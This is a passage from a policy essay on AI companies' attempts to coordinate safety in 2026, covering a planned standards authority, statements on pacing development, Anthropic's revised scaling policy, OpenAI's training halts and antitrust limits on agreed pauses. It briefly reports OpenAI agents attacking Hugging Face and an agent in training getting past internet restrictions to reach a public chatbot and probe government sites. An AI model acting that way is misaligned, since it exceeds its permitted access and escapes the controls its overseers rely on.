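Meta and Nvidia signed this accord even though their chief executives had opposed the draft order. It leaves each company to run its own controls and choose its own auditor, so neither had to accept rules written by the authority's three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, which is a large part of what the founders had planned for the authority. These meetings include Meta in the discussion. They could help the authority by bringing in more companies, or make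 it look unnecessary.

In early October, Trump announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. (He had signed an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Under the White House's plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The government could therefore return to the project it had declined to oversee.

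The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The deadline falls around mid-February 2027, near the end of the period in which the founders hoped to launch. The founders may prefer to see what the task force wants before they commit to a design.

### What the authority would do

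The plan gives the authority four main functions, according to 李:

- It would support tests of new models by third parties before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

The rules on voluntary commitments could settle recurring disputes like the one in 2025, when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Certified auditors would also strengthen the White House accord, because a company that can hire any auditor may choose a lenient one. But developers promised the White House that they would arrange outside evaluations by December 31, 2026, so many will probably pick their first auditors before the authority can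 certify any.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to supplement its testing. Without a clear division of work, a developer could face two reviews of the same model. If each review took 30 days and they ran one after the other, the developer would wait 60 days.

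The founders did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although a model that reached the capability threshold could fall under the standards later. It is unclear how the authority could make an unwilling company take part.

Stan notes that the reports set out no enforcement powers. The most natural one would be to withhold certification from a company that failed a test or did not pay its share of the inspectors' wages, which the authority could do because a certificate is a club good. But losing the certificate would matter to a company only if someone else demanded it, and Roberts and Ziosi found no customer of AI developers powerful enough to do so.

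The reported plan omits two parts of Hassabis's proposal. One is the requirement that models pass the tests before entering the US market, which needs a law or at least a regulator. The other is the power to coordinate a slowdown, which would burden members the most and could expose them to antitrust claims. The reports rely on anonymous sources and may be incomplete, but they suggest that between July and September the plan lost its most demanding elements and kept those that mainly require money and experts' time.

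### Too weak, or too strong against newcomers

According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI labs policing themselves. They have good reason to doubt it, given the records of Responsible Care and the oil industry's own safety standards.

The comparison with FINRA also supports the critics. FINRA can discipline firms because membership is compulsory and a public body supervises it. The authority would copy FINRA's form without either feature. This objection applies much more to the reported plan than to Hassabis's original proposal, which included federal oversight from the beginning.

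One reply is that a voluntary start can prepare for something stronger. Hassabis wants to show that the tests work before anyone makes them compulsory, because a bad test with legal force could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government and other affected groups to take part. Voluntary safety frameworks did develop into legal requirements in Europe and California, but legislators there were willing to act, while the American president has told companies to police themselves.

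A person 李 does not name, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, suggested more cynically that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to address public worries, and that it may not solve the problem. The authority's founders could answer this criticism by publishing a budget, a timetable for tests and the penalties for failing them.

Other critics fear that the authority's power would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms bend rules to serve their own interests. Three market leaders that define what counts as a frontier model, write the tests and certify the auditors could make it harder for other developers to compete. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who may have little say in its standards.

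Part of this worry is about fixed costs. If a full set of tests and audits cost $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. Founders could also write tests that suit their own way of working. Hassabis's proposal asks developers to deal with serious flaws found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do so in a day, but a developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

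That difference is also a reason to test open models with particular care, because a mistake is permanent. The proposal does give smaller competitors some protection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. In the reported plan, the founders would be evaluated first, so they would initially bear costs that Meta would not. The danger of capture would grow later, when followers reached a threshold that the leaders had set. It would be sensible to have people from outside the founding companies set the threshold, and to base fees on revenue, as FINRA does in part.

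Critics who want stronger rules and critics who fear capture can both support a public regulator as a remedy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals for one in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, a power that the reported plan for the authority lacks.

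These bills are closer to Amodei's proposal than to Hassabis's, and they would cover companies that refuse to join a private authority. They would not remove the risk of capture, since large companies also lobby regulators and know more about their own models than officials do. None of the bills had become law by December 4, 2026, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would begin only 18 months after it passed. A private authority could operate during that time, and a new regulator could later take over its tests and trained auditors. But the private authority could also give legislators a reason to postpone the bills.

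### Free riding, bargaining and waiting

Hassabis published a fairly detailed design that any rival could use, and three competitors then formed a working group to develop it. Under the simplest theory of collective action, each company would have left this work to the others, because writing an institution's rules is a public good. But the companies had several reasons to make the effort. They were few, each had a great deal to lose from a public backlash, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents of their own to answer for. Their employees were also asking for ways to slow development down.

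So far, though, the known investment consists of an essay, meetings and lists of names. The theory's prediction of free riding is strongest when contributions are expensive, and no member has yet had to pay for a large testing staff or delay a valuable model at the authority's request. The case contradicts the claim that rivals will not start to organise, but it does not show whether they will contribute once doing so becomes expensive.

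The founders' readiness to proceed without Meta also differs from the results of Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, in which groups of four usually rejected an organisation that only three players would join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not need Meta's vote, and they may expect to bring the company in later through the capability threshold.

In the experiments and the race models, outsiders can benefit from an institution without contributing to it, but they cannot stop others from building it. Meta's role shows that this theory is incomplete. Meta and Nvidia could lobby the White House, and they appear to have helped stop the version of the plan that might have bound them. The companies with the most to lose from compulsory membership had a strong reason to act before it was introduced.

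Disagreement over the design hindered cooperation less than the bargaining model would suggest. The head of Google's AI laboratory wanted a body like FINRA and Anthropic's chief executive wanted one like the aviation regulator, but within about three months both companies were working on the same plan. Anthropic could agree while giving up little, because joining a voluntary authority does not stop it from campaigning for a law. The harder choices, such as who runs the tests and which companies must take them, were still undecided in late September. Companies may still hold out for their preferred answers once these choices start to burden them.

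The companies and the government also spent part of 2026 waiting for each other, much as the firms in Stokey's model wait for a policy decision. The three developers first sought a federal framework, and the White House then asked them for a consensus before it would go further. This standoff ended when the draft order collapsed, because waiting was then unlikely to produce a public body soon. The new task force may restore the incentive to wait.

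It is less clear whether the founders needed a disaster to act. Amodei argued for a regulator in June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he based his argument on what a new model could do rather than on harm it had caused. 李 reports that the attack made the need for common standards feel more urgent, and the joint plan became public only after the attack. If the founders keep to their timetable, they will open the authority within about nine months of OpenAI's disclosure, roughly as quickly as US utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island.

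## What AI companies say and do under competitive pressure

Executives and researchers at the leading AI companies often say that they would slow down, or do more for safety, if their rivals did too. Collective action theory predicts that companies in their position would feel this way. But a company with no wish to slow down could say the same, so such statements are weak evidence on their own. Companies' actions are better evidence. In 2026 several companies had to choose between speed and caution, and they sometimes chose caution.

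### Statements from inside the companies

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, AI company employees asked for ways to slow development. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that once AI automates AI research, AI capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. They also wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

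The signatories were in effect asking governments to fund the setup of an institution that may never be used. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the US government to help prepare the tools in case society later needs to buy time, but that they did not want a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further and said he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

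OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Andrew Trask estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Many employees may not have seen the statement on that first day. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatures are anonymous, which may mean that some employees thought signing could hurt them.

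Anthropic had made a longer case in June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that describes how AI is speeding up its own development. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its software. The length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in 20 months, the time the Frontier Model Forum spent on its information-sharing agreement.

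Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Verification looks especially hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Inspection systems for arms treaties took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark believe AI developers have much less time.

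If such systems existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so, which is a forecast rather than a promise. Favaro and Clark add that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less, since this would mainly change which company is ahead.

Critics found this too convenient. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the July statement by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion days before its June essay. A warning that a company's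 models may soon build their own successors could also impress investors.

Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, rejected such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That is believable, but most employees do not decide when their company releases a model. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the statement's language.

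Appearing willing to slow down helps a company reassure regulators and recruit researchers who worry about safety, and the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree to slow down too. The statements therefore cannot prove that any company would keep an agreement. They do make it hard for the companies to claim later that they had not understood the problem. They also let employees at rival companies know that others share their concern, which Schulman gave as a reason for signing. That knowledge is useful if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would prefer to slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

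Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company in September because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His account is harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his job and criticised his own employer, but it is still one person's view of why the companies behave as they do.

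### How experts rate the danger of competition

Many people outside the companies also consider the race dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts to rate 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

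The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Only one other risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, scored as high. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), assuming organisations and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or, at a much lower threshold, more than $100 billion in financial losses.

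The experts were more hopeful about a scenario in which people took practical steps to reduce the risks. Even then, they gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, but its chance was still above 5%. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

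These ratings support the view that competition is a serious danger and that people can do something about it, but they are not direct evidence on whether competition stops companies from paying for joint institutions. The theory that the ratings seem to confirm may also have influenced the experts who gave them. Many of the paper's co-authors served as experts, and one co-author, The Anh Han, built several of the race models.

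### Promises and releases

In March 2023, Elon Musk and a group of AI experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for shared safety protocols, according to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched a new developer, xAI, that July. OpenAI halted some training in August 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported was the first time the company had paused development over safety.

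The letter's failure fits the claim that nobody will stop first, but it does not show that competition was the reason. The developers may have disagreed with the letter. It also gave them no way to check whether their rivals had stopped, so even a company that agreed with it had little assurance that the others would stop too.

Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence, because the company explained it in terms of competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

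Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and another of more ambitious safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone.

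It still promises to delay its models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and a clear lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match their safeguards, and delay until it can |
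| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's list, but it is the most dangerous situation in the race models. The policy resembles a move in an assurance game, since Anthropic will hold back if it has strong evidence that the others are holding back. If every developer adopted this policy, all of them might be careful or all of them might race, depending on how well they could check one another. A joint institution could provide those checks.

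Competition explains only part of the change, because Anthropic also faced two problems that a developer with no rivals would have faced. First, Anthropic (2026) found that it often could not establish from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for any company to achieve without government help.

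Anthropic also acknowledged that when it gave up the promise, it had not yet faced the choice it feared between pausing and falling behind. Under the old policy, it had introduced strong safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, acting alone and at what it called reasonable cost. Competition seems to have weakened its most demanding promise without preventing less demanding investments.

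OpenAI had given itself similar freedom in 2025. It announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models in quick succession. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026), five days after its essay on pausing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that summer and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. When Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed the July statement, he commented that more consequential models would arrive "every couple of weeks" at the current pace. Short gaps between releases suggest that rivals are putting pressure on one another, but they do not show whether any company skipped a test or turned down a joint project to keep up.

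### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt, announced on August 18. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

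The Hugging Face attack was one reason for the halt. The other was a test result on August 7, which suggested that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. This voluntary promise therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI somewhat, even though nobody could enforce it.

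OpenAI had less to lose from the halt than its announcement might suggest. Some training continued, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale less than four weeks after the worrying test. Altman had said the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even so, OpenAI paused without its closest rival, Anthropic, which had argued days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

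The second halt followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the pause on September 25 and said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

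Anthropic may have slowed some work too. After accidents involving its own models, it moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This is a single newspaper report, and it does not include the length of the pause.

These halts contradict the literal claim that no company can slow down alone, but not the weaker claim that no company can stay slow for long while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 20 days altogether, or 5% to 6% of a year. Even in Gan's model of the race, a company will accept a short delay by itself if it removes enough danger. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom said the August effort looked genuine, but its strength and duration would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify that a model is safe.

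A short halt is also a poor substitute for a shared institution. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, did not have to share secrets or accept anyone else's judgement, and received much of the benefit. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has urgent reasons to prevent a repeat, including its reputation and legal position. A member of a joint safety body pays every year, partly to protect competitors and the public, and may have to stop when it would rather continue.

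OpenAI's new monitoring system more closely resembles an institution because it still requires extra computing power after training resumes. The system checks models for dangerous behaviour while they train and use tools, and it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI has not revealed what share of the computing power it uses to run its models is covered, but if it were half, the system would add 10% to that total. The company adopted the system without any assurance that rivals would do the same, so competition does not rule out lasting investment in safety.

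Developers have made no comparable commitment to joint bodies, which have small budgets. They seem to spend more readily on safeguards for their own systems than on institutions whose benefits they would share, much as the public goods game predicts.

### Investors, China, doubt and government

Investors could make a company hurry even if it had no rivals. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, The Next Web reported, and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. A long pause would delay the revenue needed to pay for it. This pressure is hard to separate from competition, since investors compare each company with the others. It also has limits, as OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

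American officials more often point to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Donald Trump also refused to slow AI development, although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same objection to the July statement, asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down.

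The China objection is a strong argument against a long halt by American companies alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. On this view, the objection is a reason to negotiate with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

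Fear of China is a weaker objection to a modest slowdown than to a large one. Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He thinks slowing such AI from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Fear of China also cannot explain why companies spend so little on joint research or incident reporting, since neither would do more than barely delay them.

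Some people sincerely doubt that the danger is large enough to justify slowing down. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement. A company that believes the risk is small will refuse to pay for a joint body, and to outsiders its refusal looks the same as free riding.

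Doubt is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". People who hold such views may still think that today's models are safe enough to release and that it is not quite time to slow down. That position would reconcile their warnings with their companies' releases, but it also lets them postpone the decision to slow down indefinitely.

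The companies may also be waiting for the government. When OpenAI endorsed the July statement, it said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its record in state politics makes this harder to accept at face value. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits. OpenAI might reply that it prefers one national rule to many state rules, and Altman has said he would welcome a federal framework. Still, if OpenAI has opposed the rules that states proposed, it cannot blame governments alone for the lack of rules.

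Rivalry among the companies best explains the form of Anthropic's new promises, which explicitly depend on what competitors do. Doubt probably matters more at Meta. China and the wish for federal action help explain why companies make their requests to Washington. None of these explains OpenAI's halts, which followed accidents and a worrying test result, so a company's own experience of danger also seems to matter.

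### The state legislators' request

On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators did not mean it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

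In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees had asked the government to help build the tools. The legislators instead wanted the companies to begin without the government. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

No company appears to have answered directly, but the leading developers soon moved closer to the legislators' position. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. Coxon's resignation a few days earlier had added to the pressure. Amodei published a plan that included common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, although whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down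 is a separate question.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to one part of Amodei's plan, which was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could monitor its safety practices. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. This is an upfront investment because it exposes a company's secrets before rivals have exposed theirs. It could also supply some of the verification that a joint slowdown would need. Its value will depend on how much the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on whether OpenAI follows through.

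Agreement on pace has been much slower. As of early December the companies had not announced a pacing framework, and the reported plan for a standards authority includes no power to coordinate a slowdown. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In June Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a pause. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want that option without wanting to use it yet, but the November essay gives rivals less reason to expect that Anthropic would stop first.

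## How antitrust law raises the cost of cooperation

The leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but an agreement among them to slow down could break competition law. Founders of a coordination institution therefore have to pay lawyers, work out what they may discuss and accept the chance of a lawsuit before the institution has prevented any harm. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year on such questions.

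Companies can be exposed to antitrust liability from the day they sign an agreement. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites a Justice Department manual that treats the agreement itself as the offence in criminal antitrust cases, even if nobody has acted on it.

To use invented figures, suppose a court found that a joint pause had cost subscribers $500 million. Successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so the companies would owe $1.5 billion. Even a 2% chance of that outcome is an expected cost of $30 million, ten times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025.

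The first group to try such an arrangement bears most of this risk. If it wins in court, later groups can copy the arrangement with much less risk. Legal certainty is therefore a public good, and each company has a reason to let someone else test the law.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two main ways courts apply it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

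Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, a company can present evidence that its agreement led to better products, whereas under the per se rule a plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on how many football games its members could televise. The Court said that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It applied the rule of reason instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still ruled against the association.

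AI developers could try to use the same exception by arguing that customers will not trust advanced AI unless its makers agree on common tests. The argument works better for a testing standard than for a pause. Football teams need shared rules to play at all, but an AI developer can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more direct obstacle. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not justify limiting competition by arguing that it was dangerous.

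The argument for a pause, that competition makes developers careless, is similar to the one the engineers lost with in court. However, the engineers' ban applied to every project, dangerous or not, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test. Felstead also suggests that courts might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had accepted that distinction.

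### From shared research to an agreed pause

Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and jointly built test models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. The next table gives a rough ranking based on that analysis.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What could raise the risk |
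|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Low | Including prices, sales plans or release dates |
| Pooling computing power for safety tests | Low | Using the pool to coordinate commercial work |
| Setting technical standards | Low to moderate | Writing a standard that shuts out competitors |
| Testing one another's unreleased models | Moderate | Learning when a rival will launch and what its product can do |
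| Agreeing to pause development or delay releases | High | Binding promises and penalties |

Antitrust law prohibits price fixing even when the motive is good, so two developers would probably break the law if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models in order to fund more safety research. They would take a similar risk if one promised to stay out of the consumer market and the other out of the business market, even if they only wanted to avoid duplicating safety work. A joint safety body can avoid both problems fairly easily, because it doesn't need to discuss prices or customers.

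Fear of antitrust law may already limit useful projects. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones, although protecting trade secrets would have been reason enough.

Along with free riding and the difficulty of verification, antitrust law helps explain why developers have set up information sharing but not a slowdown.

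### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead uses to examine how the design of a pause affects its legality. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
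3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and add safety precautions.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose one company's new model fails a test because it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under this scheme, its rivals would stop developing and releasing similar models too. The first company would lose less ground by disclosing the failure, and its rivals would have time to check whether their models had the same capability. But customers would have to wait for new products from every company in the scheme. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead finds that their legal risks differ greatly.

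| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It signed a contract with its rivals | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | It signed a separate contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
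| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it to | None for a pause that the law requires |

A mutual auditor avoids a direct contract between rivals, but each developer still promises to stop when the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. One company's test result therefore limits another company's output, much as it would under a direct agreement. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the companies' argument that the rule of reason should apply. The companies' defence would be much weaker if the auditor could order a pause at its own discretion.

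The pause agreements that avoid legal risk without a new law are also the least likely to hold. An effective pause needs commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties for companies that break the rules. Felstead points out that these features also help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In Han and colleagues' race model, companies kept their safety commitments because breaking one led to a large penalty. A real contract with such a penalty would give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

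Companies have more freedom when they respond to one another without an agreement. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the principle that rivals don't violate Section 1 merely by taking one another's likely behaviour into account. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back because each expects the other to resume racing if it does, so they might stay within the law. Anthropic's policy of matching its competitors' safeguards is probably safer than a contract for the same reason. If the companies hired a joint evaluator to confirm that everyone was holding back, a court could more easily find an agreement.

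OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement with a competitor. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable general AI first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone else's agreement. But the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement could count as an illegal limit on output. The charter's conditions are so vague that the question may never arise.

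### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of September 12, 2026, that the government could help by mediating safety talks between developers, or at least by enabling them. He wrote that officials would not have to attend, but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

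Developers can share test methods under existing antitrust law with little risk. An antitrust waiver would be more useful for discussing how fast each company should develop its models, but a waiver that covers those discussions would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them.

Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

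The subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful profit-seeking companies could let AI escape human control. The subscribers therefore accept that AI may need limits but object to how the companies were pursuing a slowdown.

The case will depend largely on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. Four executives can hold the same opinion without promising one another anything, and the companies had not announced a pacing framework by early December. The lack of an announced framework would also make it harder to show that subscribers had lost anything. But Amodei had proposed cooperation and the others answered within hours, so the plaintiffs can argue that the statements were an offer and acceptance.

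Even a weak case costs money to defend, and this one was filed before the companies had built anything. It also gives their lawyers a reason to discourage them from publicly supporting a rival's safety proposal. That could make cooperation harder to start, because developers in an assurance game need to know that others are willing to join.

### Whether the fear is justified

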